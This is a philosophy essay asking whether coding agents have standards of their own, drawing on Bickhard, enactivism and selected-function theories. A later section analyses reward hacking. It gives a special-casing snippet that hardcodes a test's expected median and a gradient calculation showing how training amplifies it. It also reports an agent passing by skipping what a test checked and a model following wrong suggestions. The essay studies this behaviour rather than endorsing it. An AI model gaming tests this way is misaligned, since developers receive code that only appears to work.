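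Some failures produce no error message. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a command that requests data from a web server and passes it to a second program. The server had never started, and the first program was set to suppress error messages, so it returned nothing. The paper's model predicted that the second program would receive an empty input and report an error. If the command had only made the request, the agent would have seen just an empty line. An agent that expected data could tell from this that something had gone wrong, but one that only reacted to words like "FAILED" would miss it. Silent failures would therefore be a useful way to test whether an agent anticipates results.

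The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the standard rather than the message. Bickhard's point about inputs doesn't make the developer's wish for 2.5 the agent's own standard.

### Thermostats and build scripts

If a mismatch between an indicated result and the actual one is enough to make an error the system's own, many simple devices seem to qualify. A build script, which is a list of commands that assembles a program, might download a file from one server and try a second if the download doesn't return a success code. The script specifies a process and an end state for it, and does something else if that state doesn't occur. Bickhard says that a pointer to a subsystem, together with pointers to its final states, is sufficient for the basic form of interactive representation. By that standard, a failed download seems to be an error for the script itself. The same seems to apply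 to a thermostat that turns on the heating but doesn't reach its set-point.

A defender could accept this and say that norms come in degrees, with the thermostat at the bottom and the coding agent higher up. Symons and Abumusab make a similar proposal about agency, which they think we should study in dimensions and degrees. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) reply that a system with some agent-like qualities is still different in kind from an agent. An electric door, for example, interacts with its surroundings, but it isn't up to the door how it does so. A scale would let us say that a coding agent can detect more kinds of error than a build script, but we would still need to know where on the scale an error begins to count as the system's own.

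Another reply is that a thermostat has a fixed response, whereas an agent can choose. After the missing-file message, a coding agent can search the folder, create the file, ask the developer or conclude that the request contained a typo. *Artificial Intelligence and the Body* (Susser, 2013) quotes Bickhard making a similar contrast between a candle flame and a bacterium. The flame keeps itself burning by melting wax and drawing in air, but it "has no options". The bacterium swims when moving towards more sugar and tumbles when moving towards less. But a thermostat also switches between two activities depending on what it detects, so having options can't be what separates the bacterium from the thermostat.

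The defender could instead use the criterion of choosing between options by their anticipated results, as the agent did when it repaired the mail server. This excludes the simple thermostat and the build script, whose responses their designers fixed in advance. But a chess program also chooses its moves by predicting their results, and its opponent's reply can prove the prediction wrong. Most people would still say that winning is the programmers' goal and not the program's. The criterion also seems to exclude the bacterium, which Bickhard treats as a basic case of a system with norms, if it switches between swimming and tumbling without comparing their results.

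A third reply appeals to learning. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that what an agent does must depend partly on what it has learned as an individual. They conclude that the language models of 2024 weren't yet agents, but they don't rule out artificial agents. A coding agent learns in this sense while the failed command stays in its context. Developers can also use prediction errors to change the model itself. In *WMLLM* (2026), an agent has to predict the results of a proposed solution before trying it, and its prediction error becomes part of the training signal. This is closer to Bickhard's learner than training on a pass or fail score alone, since the model changes partly because its own anticipation failed.

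Requiring a system to learn from false anticipations doesn't exclude every thermostat, because some learn how long a house takes to warm up. If the owner wants 20 degrees at seven in the morning and the house is still at 18, such a thermostat can correct its estimate and start earlier the next day. It indicated a result that didn't occur, and it changed what it does. We would still hesitate to say that the cold morning was bad for the thermostat, because the owner chose the temperature and is the one who is cold.

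Choice and learning affect which errors a system can detect and how well it can correct them, and a good coding agent is far better than any thermostat at both. But they don't explain why a result should count as a failure for the system. The bacterium will starve if it keeps swimming away from sugar, while a thermostat that leaves the house cold, or an agent that returns the wrong median, can keep running as before.

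## The view that norms require something at stake

On one view, a bacterium's wrong turn is an error for the bacterium itself because it could starve. A thermostat or a language model can't make that kind of error, because it has nothing comparable to lose. Bickhard's version of the view starts from the physics of why some things last.

### Atoms, flames and bacteria

An atom needs nothing from its surroundings and lasts until something hits it hard enough to break it up. It would survive in a sealed box, where a candle flame would soon go out. Bickhard explains the difference by thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which temperatures and concentrations have evened out. An atom can reach equilibrium with its surroundings and still be an atom, but a flame exists only while something keeps it far from equilibrium.

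Some processes are sustained from outside. Chemists can keep a reaction going by pumping fresh chemicals into a vat, and the reaction stops when they turn off the pumps. A candle flame helps to sustain itself by melting wax, drawing in air and keeping the temperature high enough for burning. This makes it self-maintaining, but it has no other activity to switch to if the wax runs low.

Swimming helps keep a bacterium alive while the sugar concentration is rising, but works against its survival when the concentration is falling. Tumbling points it in a new direction. Because the bacterium detects whether the concentration is rising or falling and switches between swimming and tumbling accordingly, it can keep maintaining itself as conditions change. This is recursive self-maintenance, which Bickhard places near the bottom of a scale of autonomy that includes all living things.

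Bickhard defines a process as serving a function insofar as it helps keep a far-from-equilibrium system in existence. Melting the wax serves a function for a candle flame, whereas nothing has to be done to keep an atom in existence. In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) says that he turned to thermodynamics because a norm needs a better and a worse side, and few distinctions in physics have that asymmetry. Positive and negative charge differ, for example, but neither is a failure to be the other.

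A part can also have a function that it fails to serve. A stopped heart, for example, still has the function of pumping. According to Bickhard, it has this function because other processes in the body presuppose that it pumps. Blood can't carry oxygen to the muscles unless something in the heart's position pumps it.

By the same reasoning, anticipation serves a function, because the frog's indications of what it can do next help it avoid wasting effort on actions its surroundings don't allow. When a tongue flick doesn't end in state E, the mismatch is a failure because the frog depends on eating.

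### Whether persistence can ground a norm

A candle flame goes out without wax, but it doesn't obviously follow that anything ought to happen. This is David Hume's objection to deriving norms from facts. As Bickhard reconstructs it, an argument with purely factual premises can introduce a new term such as "ought" only by defining it. Repeatedly replacing such terms with their definitions would leave a conclusion that contained only factual terms.

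Bickhard answers that not every definition allows such a replacement. David Hilbert's axioms for geometry, for example, define "point" and "line" together, by how points and lines relate to each other, so no phrase can replace "point". If norms enter through definitions of this kind, Hume's argument doesn't exclude them.

That removes an obstacle, but it doesn't show that persistence gives rise to norms. Bickhard himself says that stability isn't normative and contributions are normative only in relation to it. A critic could accept that the flame depends on wax, whether or not anyone is watching, and still deny that this dependence is a norm. Few people would say that blowing out a candle is bad for the flame. The bacterium is a more convincing case because it also detects when things are going badly and responds. But if detection makes the difference, persistence alone can't be enough for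 norms.

### What a failed test changes

To apply this to the agent that wrote the faulty median function, we first have to decide what the system is. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) find this hard to say for language models. The system could be the text as the model transforms it, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

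The weights are a stored file. Like the atom, the file stays as it is if nobody touches it, and a failed test doesn't shorten how long it lasts. The hardware is more like the vat, because a chip needs a continuous supply of current to keep computing. But the data centre supplies the same power whether the function returns 3 or 2.5.

The system might instead be the session, which exists only while the agent works on the task. If lasting longer were the standard, the session would do better by failing tests, because a failure usually prolongs it by sending the agent back to edit the code, while a pass lets it finish.

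So for each of these candidates, the agent's being right about medians does not help it continue to exist. This application is an inference, but it agrees with what Bickhard has said about computers in general.

### Bickhard on computers and robots

*Dr. Mark Bickhard* (Faggella, 2015) quotes Bickhard as saying that "computers simply aren't normative" and that he doesn't think they ever could be. Discussing Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, he gave two reasons why it couldn't think. One was that it didn't interact with the world, which a coding agent does. His more fundamental reason was that a computer's anticipations can't be correct or incorrect, because nothing can succeed or fail for a computer. Emerj, which also reported his views, describes this as a computer having no stake in its own existence.

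He was only slightly more hopeful about robots. Faggella reports his argument that a robot runs on a battery and gets closer to equilibrium as the battery drains. This doesn't seem to separate robots from living things, because a bacterium without food also runs down, and a robot vacuum cleaner acts to prevent this by returning to its charger. His comparison of a robot's parts to rocks is more helpful. A robot with a flat battery can stand in a cupboard for a year and work again once someone charges it, but sugar won't revive a bacterium that has starved to death. The contrast isn't perfectly sharp, because seeds and bacterial spores can also survive for years with very little activity.

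Bickhard allowed that machines could have norms. He said that future robots "might have a stake in the world", and that there would then be a difference between successful and unsuccessful indications of what they could do. Since robots have to learn how to get around, he thought they could begin to acquire a stake by maintaining what they had learned.

These remarks are hard to reconcile with Bickhard's 1998 paper on robots. If a stake creates the difference between successful and unsuccessful indications, there is no such difference for robots with nothing at stake. Yet in that paper he attributes such indications to robots without mentioning a stake. We can't simply assume he thought of the condition later, because he cites his own work from 1993 for the account of norms in far-from-equilibrium systems.

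The texts fit together better if the robot paper describes how a machine could detect a mismatch and the thermodynamic account explains why a mismatch would be a failure. On this reading, the robots of 1998 could detect mismatches but had no norms, and Bickhard went too far when he said that their indications were true or false for the robots themselves. He could keep that claim only by dropping the thermodynamic condition, but then he would have no answer to the case of the toy car with a lamp, which detects that it has left its groove even though nothing makes this a failure. Like the robots, a coding agent could at best detect mismatches.

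### Precariousness

Enactivists, who explain the mind as arising from the activity of living bodies, reach a similar conclusion from how organisms are organised. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) define an autonomous system as a network of processes in which each process enables at least one other and is enabled by at least one other. The network is precarious if its processes would break down without this support. In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs, so if either stops working, the other does too.

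A system of this kind determines for itself what is good and bad for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium because its metabolism uses it, and a poison is bad because it damages the membrane or the metabolism. Kiverstein and colleagues add a third property, adaptivity. An adaptive system responds to changes that are taking it towards the limits of what it can survive, before it reaches them. Adaptivity allows for errors that aren't fatal. A well-fed bacterium that swims the wrong way for a second is in no danger, but it has still made an error by its own standard.

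Bickhard objects that "precarious" is already a normative word, and that enactivists don't explain how the norm in it arises. He also doubts that living things always form distinct individuals. A patch of crabgrass spreads by runners, some alive and some decaying, so there may be no fact about how many plants it contains. For an enactivist, a language model fails the test because it isn't an individual that produces itself, whereas for Bickhard it fails because nothing it does keeps it in existence, whether or not it has a clear boundary.

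Barandiaran and Almendros apply three conditions for agency to language models. The first is individuality, which models lack because people and other machines create and maintain them. The second is having norms of one's own, which models lack because they aren't precarious and their training objective comes from outside. The third is being the source of one's own activity. A chatbot mostly reacts to prompts, but Barandiaran and Almendros grant that a model partly meets this condition when software for planning and using tools lets it give itself commands. A coding agent that decides for itself to run the tests and inspect a file comes closer to meeting it than the ChatGPT they mainly discuss.

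They also take it as a sign of missing norms that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but never "realizes" them unprompted. This is weaker evidence than the argument from precariousness. When a coding agent reads a failed test and fixes the function it wrote, nobody has asked it to look for a mistake. The test result could count as a prompt, but people also discover many of their errors only because something happens to them. And a system that misses its errors is bad at detecting them, but so is a bacterium. The argument from precariousness would apply equally to a model that caught every mistake it made.

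### Machines that maintain themselves

If machines lack a stake, perhaps engineers could give them one. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, imagines a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one. It performs the task its designers set, but the task has no relevance for the machine. Sims proposes that designers aim for self-concern, a system's tendency to return to states in which it can go on maintaining itself. The system has to measure its own physical condition, compare it with the range in which it can keep working, and act on the difference. It doesn't need feelings or beliefs about itself.

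A thermostat doesn't qualify, because its set-point has nothing to do with what the thermostat needs. A computer processor that slows down when it gets too hot is closer to what Sims describes, because the limit protects the processor. But he thinks self-concern also requires three other features of living things, though even these aren't sufficient. An organism takes in energy and controls how it uses that energy, including to rebuild itself. The parts of its body that touch its surroundings carry information about both the surroundings and its own condition. And its smaller and larger parts depend on one another to survive. The processor doesn't rebuild itself, and it slows down at the same temperature whether the median function it is running is right or wrong.

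The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks ordinary engineering could go much further. His *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* describes a solar-powered robot that moves towards the light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if it runs out of power. It detects faulty parts, orders replacements and installs them, and it has to reject fakes that would ruin it. It also repairs cracks in its plastic shell. He calls this a minimal case of autopoiesis, the term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used for a system's continual production of itself.

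One might object that the robot only installs parts that others have made. Schwitzgebel replies that people also rely on nutrients, such as vitamins, that their bodies can't make. One might also object that organisms renew themselves all the time, not just when something breaks, but we can put the robot in an acidic environment where it must constantly recoat its shell. He even suggests that his desktop computer might already qualify, since it draws power, checks itself for errors, repels viruses and sometimes gets him to replace its parts.

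Schwitzgebel is arguing against the claim that AI systems can't be conscious because they don't produce themselves, but his robot is also a good test of the view that norms need a stake. On this view, the robot makes an error of its own when it installs a fake that ruins it. So the view doesn't exclude machines as such, although a defender would probably not want to include the desktop computer.

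Now suppose that the robot also writes code. A wrong median still wouldn't matter to it unless its survival depended on its code. Customers could pay it for each function that passes their tests, and it could spend the money on spare parts. A failed test would then leave it with fewer parts, so on this view the robot would have failed. But its survival depends on getting paid, and it would lose nothing by this standard if it could change the test so that 3 passed. The stake gives the robot a norm of satisfying its customers' checks, which isn't the same as a norm of getting medians right.

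The fact that people arranged the payments doesn't seem to stop this norm from being the robot's own. If a laboratory rat gets food only when it presses a lever, pressing the lever matters to the rat because it already needed food, even though an experimenter set up the connection. By contrast, an engineer could connect an ordinary computer to a switch that cuts its power whenever a test fails. This wouldn't give the computer much of a stake, since it would work as well as before once someone turned it back on.

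### Agents and weights that people discard

A defender could reply that coding agents already have something at stake. If an agent keeps writing bad code, users will switch to another one, and eventually the developer will stop running it. Training also replaces weights that produce failing programs with slightly different weights.

But the same is true of chairs. People throw away chairs that collapse and may keep comfortable ones for decades, so good chairs tend to last longer than bad ones. Yet a chair doesn't have to do anything to stay in existence, and a broken one would last well in an attic. Weights are similar, because failing a test doesn't make them decay. Someone has to delete or change them, which in Bickhard's terms is like the blow that breaks up an atom.

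The comparison with evolution also does little to show that these agents have something at stake. Evolutionary algorithms are programs that generate many candidate solutions and build on the ones with the highest scores. Sims points out that designers choose how to score the candidates, whereas an organism's surroundings affect whether it survives. Training might still give a system functions because of what it selects for, but that is a different argument from one about stakes.

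The reply works better for a running service than for a file. A service needs electricity, servers and staff. Its customers pay for these, and they may leave if its code is bad. Good code therefore helps the service keep running, somewhat as the flame's heat helps the flame. But the business seems to be what maintains itself here, and the model is only one part of it. A wrong median would be an error for the business. We could add that the model has a function within the business, as the heart has one within the body, and so fails when it gets the median wrong. But the model would have that norm only because the business depends on it.

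### Norms with no survival at stake

The median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5 whether or not anyone's life depends on it. Similarly, a mistake in a proof is still a mistake even if it doesn't threaten the mathematician's survival, and she would regard it as her own. If norms of one's own had to concern survival, her mistake would seem to belong to her no more than a wrong median belongs to the agent that computed it.

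A wrong answer can also be more useful for survival than the correct one. Someone choosing between two bushes may gather more berries by making a quick estimate than by counting exactly. The estimate serves its function even though the number is wrong. So contributing to survival can't be what makes a sum correct, even if it helps to explain why people came to care about sums.

Pelland's *Grounding Normativity in Biology* discusses a similar problem for Millikan. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked what facts could show that someone's past use of a symbol followed one rule rather than another. Millikan appealed to biological purposes, but critics objected that these can't account for rules like addition, which need explicit representations. Pelland defends her by arguing that people build the intention to add out of simpler capacities, such as the approximate number system, with which we estimate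 quantities without counting. Bickhard could similarly argue that the norms of mathematics develop from simpler ones that do concern survival. He would still have to explain how an exact rule develops from capacities for which a good estimate is often enough.

Enactivists also answer that something other than a body can be at stake. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that maintains itself through what she does. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to write a good paper about GPT because such work preserves an identity that includes being a philosopher. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain error by how a system's patterns of perceiving and acting depend on one another. On this kind of account, the mathematician's mistake can be her own because checking proofs is part of who she is.

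This explains the mathematician better than survival does, but it also makes the requirement easier for a machine to meet. Kiverstein and colleagues note that robots that physically produce themselves have been hard to build, so some researchers have tried to build robots whose patterns of sensing and acting sustain themselves instead. A coding agent's routine of running tests and fixing what fails might look like such a pattern. However, a habit fades without practice. If an agent's weights are fixed, its tendency to run tests will be just as strong after a thousand sessions as after none. An agent whose weights changed with everything it did would be a better candidate, and closer to what Bickhard had in mind when he spoke of robots maintaining what they had learned.

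Other researchers look for the minimum a system would need to have norms. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) examines three minimal models of normativity to explain in naturalistic terms how living things behave adaptively. One way to require less would be to start from the fact that the bacterium itself detects a difference in sugar concentration, not its own survival. That difference existed before any bacterium used it. A system might therefore have norms if it adopted an existing gradient as a proxy for what was good for it, provided that it did so by itself and wasn't assigned the proxy.

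The number of passing tests could be a gradient of this kind for a coding agent. Usually the developer sets the goal by asking the agent to make the tests pass. But an agent might also, without being asked, write a test of whether a median function handles even-length lists, and then work until the function passed. The agent's tendency to write tests came from training, but that shouldn't rule it out, since the bacterium's tendency to follow sugar came from evolution. A better objection is that sugar concentration is a proxy for something the bacterium needs. Passing the median test can be a proxy for the developer getting a function that works, but it is hard to name anything the agent needs that it could be a proxy for.

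## The view that training gives an agent functions of its own

A kidney that has stopped filtering blood is failing at something, even if nobody knows and the person gets by on the other kidney. Many philosophers explain this failure by the kidney's history. Earlier kidneys filtered blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce, and that is why animals still have kidneys. On this account, whether a coding agent fails when it gets a median wrong depends on whether training kept some of its ways of working because of what they did, not on whether the agent has anything at stake.

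### Functions that come from selection and learning

The selected function of a part or behaviour is the effect that explains why selection or learning kept it. Animals have kidneys because earlier kidneys filtered blood, so filtering blood is their function. Kidneys also add weight to the body, but that isn't their function because it doesn't explain why animals have them. A diseased kidney still has the function of filtering blood, because the disease doesn't change what earlier kidneys did.

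Millikan bases such functions mainly on evolution, and Dretske on what an individual learns. Butlin illustrates Dretske's view with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Seeing a pellet puts the bird's visual system into a certain state. The bird happens to peck, likes the taste, and after enough repetitions the state triggers pecking. The bird learns this partly because the state usually occurs when there is a pellet to eat. For Dretske, the state then represents red pellets, so it would presumably misrepresent a red bead as a pellet.

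Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin mentions a leaking gas hose whose fumes poison everyone who comes to fix it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning them is not its function. Nicholas Shea deals with such cases by listing the processes that create functions instead of giving one general definition. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the list is natural selection, contribution to a system's persistence, and learning from feedback. Someone who accepts it can agree with Bickhard that a bacterium has norms because of what keeps it alive, but deny that this is the only way to have norms.

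### From animals to trained models

Butlin finds the same structure in natural selection and in learning. Each involves features that can persist or change, inputs from an environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features remain. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks fits this description, with the model's tendencies as the features and the verifier's score as the feedback. If training strengthens a tendency to average the two middle values when computing a median, because programs that do so pass the tests, that tendency acquires a function.

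No designer has to write this function down. The training software contains a rule for changing weights and a script that runs tests, but no list of tendencies the model should develop. Even if the developers never found out that the model habitually checks for lists of even length, the habit's function would still be a fact about how the model acquired the habit. This makes the function a candidate for a norm of the agent's own.

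*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea to training in general, holding that a configuration of weights has its function because of its role in minimising loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use a similar idea to argue that some language models have internal states that are about the world. Certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution preserved them for doing so, and they misrepresent when they fire without an edge. In a 2026 blog post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning can give a model's internal states functions in the same way. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, the states that survive are those that carry information about the world. They don't conclude that the model has a mind or understands language.

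*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that functions can change. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until children began to play with it, and now it is a toy. Later training could likewise give a language model functions it didn't have before. This replies to the objection that a model first learns to predict the next word, so whatever it does later can only serve that function.

Butlin requires more for a goal than for a function. He holds that a system has a goal only if its learning took account of how its outputs affected later inputs and rewards. The image classifier AlexNet learned to label pictures by comparing its labels with the right ones. Parts of it have functions, but Butlin denies that it has goals, because its labels had no effect on which pictures it saw next. An agent seems to qualify if training rewarded it for running a test, reading the failure and then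 fixing the code, because running the test led to a reward only through the steps that followed. On Butlin's view, such an agent keeps its goals after the developers freeze its weights, because its outputs still result from that learning.

An exact imitation of the agent might have no goals, however. Butlin imagines a network that learns to copy a reinforcement learner's every move. It would behave the same way, but its learning never took account of where the moves led. Something like this happens with real coding agents. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) discusses one called SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers kept the recorded sessions that ended with passing tests and trained it to imitate them. On Butlin's view, it would presumably have functions but no goals, although a user might not notice any difference.

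### How special-casing could become a function

A model can make its faulty median function pass without learning anything about medians:

```
if xs == [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    return 2.5
```

This is special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs without solving the general problem. Suppose that a model special-cases with probability p = 0.05 and otherwise makes an honest attempt. The verifier accepts 90% of the special-cased programs but only 40% of the honest ones, which often contain bugs. The average reward is then:

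J = 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p

With p at 0.05, this comes to 0.425. To see what training does, we can shrink the model to a single adjustable number z, called a logit, which sets the probability through the logistic function p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a z of about −2.94 gives 0.05. A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, so the gradient of the average reward is:

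dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.024

The result is positive, so training raises z and makes special-casing more likely. If each update added the current gradient to z, the model would special-case half the time after about 50 updates and 95% of the time after about 100. The growth is slow at first because there are few special-cased programs to reward.

This calculation has no term for what the designer meant by the task. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, special-casing would decline, but again only because of the pass rates. A real model has billions of weights and may get better at honest solutions as it trains, so the calculation shows only the direction in which training changes the model while special-casing passes more often than honest attempts. Verifiers sometimes reward special-casing in practice. In the SWE-agent-LM sessions, Rajan found a program that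 passed by skipping the exact item the test checked.

Growth during training isn't enough to give a behaviour a function, though. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that traits of a model's outputs change according to the Price equation, which biologists use for the average level of a trait in a population. For traits that depend only on the prompt and the output, the equation is:

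ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

- T is the average level of the trait, and ΔT is its change in one update.
- s is the amount of the trait in a particular output, for example 1 for a special-cased program and 0 for an honest one.
- ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability.

The covariance can be positive even if the trait did not contribute to the reward. In one simulation, the researchers gave each possible answer a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a trait that tended to accompany high quality. The trait spread although it had no effect on the reward. They call this hitchhiking. If careful programs happened to contain more comments, comments could spread too, without having the function of passing tests. Special-casing does contribute to the reward, because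 special-cased programs pass by returning the values the test checks for.

Another of their experiments is harder to classify. A small model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer, and got a reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate evaluation. Soubki and colleagues count this as hitchhiking because the reward didn't explicitly target agreement with the suggestion. But following a suggestion was often how the model got a correct answer, so on the selected-function account, following suggestions could well have acquired the function of producing correct answers. The model would then fail at that function when it follows a wrong suggestion.

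The account has an awkward consequence for special-casing. If training made special-casing common because special-cased programs pass, then passing is its function. A special-cased median program that passes is doing what it is for, even though it returns the wrong median for other lists. It would fail by this norm only if the verifier rejected it, perhaps because the test used randomly chosen lists. So training might give an agent a norm of its own that conflicts with the one its developers had in mind. The robot that earned its spare parts by passing customers' tests had the same problem, but here the problem can arise even if nothing is at stake for the agent.

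### Solving the task or satisfying the verifier

In the calculation, training rewarded many wrong programs. Suppose instead that the verifier compares each median function with a trusted one on thousands of random lists, so that almost no wrong program passes. Almost every program that training reinforces then solves the task and also satisfies the verifier. The training history fits both, so it is unclear whether training selected for solving the task or for satisfying the verifier. The same problem arises for the frog. If nearly all the small dark things that flew past its ancestors were flies, their history fits both a fly detector and a detector of small dark things.

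Whether an agent's function is to satisfy the verifier or to solve the task matters once a developer with only one weak test uses the agent. If the agent writes code that works only for the tested inputs, it satisfies the verifier but doesn't solve the task. We can't tell from its behaviour which function it has, because anything with a function can also fail at it.

One reason to choose "satisfy the verifier" is that the reward always depended on the verifier's verdict. If the verifier had wrongly rejected a correct program, training would have made that program less likely. Butlin's account of goals also supports this choice, because it explains an agent's actions by how they help increase reward.

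But a similar argument would give every organ the same function. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more surviving offspring, yet biologists say that the kidney's function is to filter blood, not to produce offspring, because filtering blood is how kidneys helped. Reward seems to play the same role in training as offspring do in natural selection. Honest programs earned it by computing medians, and special-cased programs by returning stored answers. It therefore seems better to give the two tendencies different functions, even within one model. The function of averaging the middle values would be to compute medians, and the function of special-casing would be to match known tests.

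This answer leaves some of the indeterminacy in place. If no list in training had more than a thousand numbers, the training history doesn't determine whether the function covers longer lists. This problem is close to Kripke's question about rules. The history also doesn't determine which function sets the standard for the whole agent when either tendency could produce the next line of code. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states track features that matter for reward but match no human concept. In that case, neither "solve the task" nor "satisfy the verifier" would describe what training selected for.

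Developers can narrow the question by scoring programs with held-out tests, which the agent never sees. A program that passes only the visible tests then gets no reward, so training separates solving the task from passing those tests. It still doesn't separate solving the task from passing both sets of tests.

### Bickhard's objections to functions from history

Bickhard objects that history makes no difference to what a system does now. He uses Millikan's example of a lion that springs into existence, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in the zoo. Its kidneys filter blood, but they have no evolutionary history, so on the historical account they have no function. Similarly, a random-number generator could produce a file with exactly the same weights as a trained agent. Both models would write the same faulty code for computing a median and repair it in the same way, but only the trained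 one would have selected functions.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this kind of result "arguably bad". Butlin accepts it and thinks that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't immediately be an agent. A defender can add that some real differences lie only in the past. The sun and a lamp could cause identical burns, but only the sun's would be a sunburn. Similarly, a selected function explains why a model has a tendency, even if it doesn't affect how the tendency works now. This answers the charge that such functions aren't real. It's a less satisfying account of what makes an error matter to the agent now, since the same things are going on in both models.

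Bickhard also makes the objection with a realistic case. When an organ first does something useful, selection hasn't yet given it a function, although it helps the animal just as much as it will later. Likewise, the first special-cased median code a model writes in training would have no selected function, while identical code written later might have one. Butlin answers that agency comes gradually, as learning explains more of what a system does, and a defender of this view could say the same about functions.

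Another objection is that the account presupposes the norms it is meant to explain. Bickhard argues that selection needs something useful to select, and that usefulness is already normative. But in the calculation, special-casing grew only because its pass rate of 0.9 was higher than the alternative's 0.4, and nobody had to find it useful. Natural selection can also work through differences in the number of offspring, without anything being good or bad in advance.

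This reply can't be complete, since the leak in the gas hose also persists because of its effects. The defender has to explain what learning and natural selection add. One answer Butlin suggests is that learning itself has a function, which comes from natural selection or from design. The bird's learning would then get its function from evolution, and a coding agent's would get it from the people who designed its training, so the agent's norms might depend on those people's purposes after all.

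Shea's reason for including learning avoids this difficulty. According to Butlin, Shea holds that learning and natural selection both build complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly, which a leaking hose doesn't do. But engineers also tune ordinary controllers until they work reliably, as Wojciech Kryszak points out in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, so a well-tuned thermostat may have selected functions too. The defender also has to explain why missing an outcome is a failure, since reliably reaching it is still a fact about what a system does.

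Bickhard's remaining objection, which he also raised about the frog, is that a system has no access to its history. He makes the same objection to Dretske's claim that an internal state comes to cause a behaviour because of what it indicates. According to Bickhard, this "because" can't be causal, since the bird has no access to the correlation between its visual state and red pellets. This seems mistaken. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would have led to food less often, and the bird wouldn't have learned to peck in that state. So the correlation affected the bird without the bird knowing about it. Similarly, pass rates change a model during training even though it never receives them as input.

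The objection is stronger as a point about detecting errors. A coding agent can't look up its training to find out what its tendencies are for, but it may not need to, just as the shop assistant can spot a counterfeit banknote without knowing who printed it. If training selected a tendency because it made tests pass, "FAILED" is good evidence that the tendency has failed, and the agent can read it and change the code. The standard would still come from the agent's history, but the agent could use the test output to detect the error. This works only for errors that the tests reveal. If the agent's function is to compute medians, a program that passes by special-casing the test inputs is an error that the test output doesn't show.

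## The view that the verifier's standard belongs to its designers

On the selected-function account, a coding agent gets its norms from training in which people chose the tasks and wrote the verifiers. One possible conclusion is that the norms still belong to those people. On this view, an agent that checks a median function against a test is like a carpenter who may be expert at checking planks against a ruler but didn't decide how long a centimetre is.

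### The argument from the ruler

Suppose a carpenter gives an apprentice a slip of paper with "30 cm" on it and asks for planks of that length. The apprentice measures every plank, notices when one is too long and cuts it again. He is using his own skill to meet a length the carpenter chose, and he would have cut the planks to 29 cm with the same care if the carpenter had written that instead.

In the median task, the test plays the role of the slip that gives the apprentice a length. If the developer had written 3 instead of 2.5, the agent's first draft would have passed, and an agent with the same weights that works only to make tests pass would have stopped there. The developer's standard and the agent's skill at meeting it seem enough to explain what the agent does, so we needn't suppose that it also has a standard of its own. Greater skill wouldn't change this, just as an apprentice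 who measures to a tenth of a millimetre still gets the length from the slip.

The comparison with a carpenter helps the argument less than it seems to, because a carpenter has a norm of his own. He wants the shelf to fit and uses the ruler to make sure it does. A defender therefore has to treat the developer as the carpenter and the agent as one of the tools. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a microscope, which contributes to a diagnosis although the physician alone is responsible for it. But a microscope doesn't compare its image with anything or change what it does when the two differ. The dispute is over whether a system that does these things is still only an instrument.

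Rafiee and Sutton accept that machines can evaluate what they do, and they describe several degrees of evaluation. A planning program checks whether it has met conditions that someone specified in advance, and the result is usually a yes or a no. A controller continuously measures how far it is from its target. Reinforcement learning evaluates an action by what it led to over time. A coding agent that runs a test suite looks most like the planning program. The training program evaluated the agent's actions by their later consequences, but it is no longer running when a developer uses the agent. So the finished agent may mostly lack the kind of evaluation that Rafiee and Sutton find in reinforcement learning.

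Rafiee and Sutton also discuss attempts to move the criteria inside the system, such as rewarding it for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings, or letting it construct goals from its own experience. They think that these methods make the standards less rigid, but that full autonomy would require the standards to arise from the system's own organisation. One might add that a researcher who rewards curiosity has still chosen curiosity, but where a standard came from can't alone settle whose it is. A parent who teaches a child to tell the truth has also chosen honesty for the child, and we don't conclude that the child's honesty belongs to the parent.

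### Haugeland on taking responsibility

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that having a standard means taking responsibility for it. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, he says that a computer reliably acts on whatever rule someone gives it in the right code. People can do this too, but they can also refuse, whereas he says a computer can't refuse to run the program with the highest priority. He calls it "absurd, and even vile" to claim that someone who refuses out of conscience is only obeying a higher-priority rule. In his view, she is distinguishing what she ought to do from what she was told to do.

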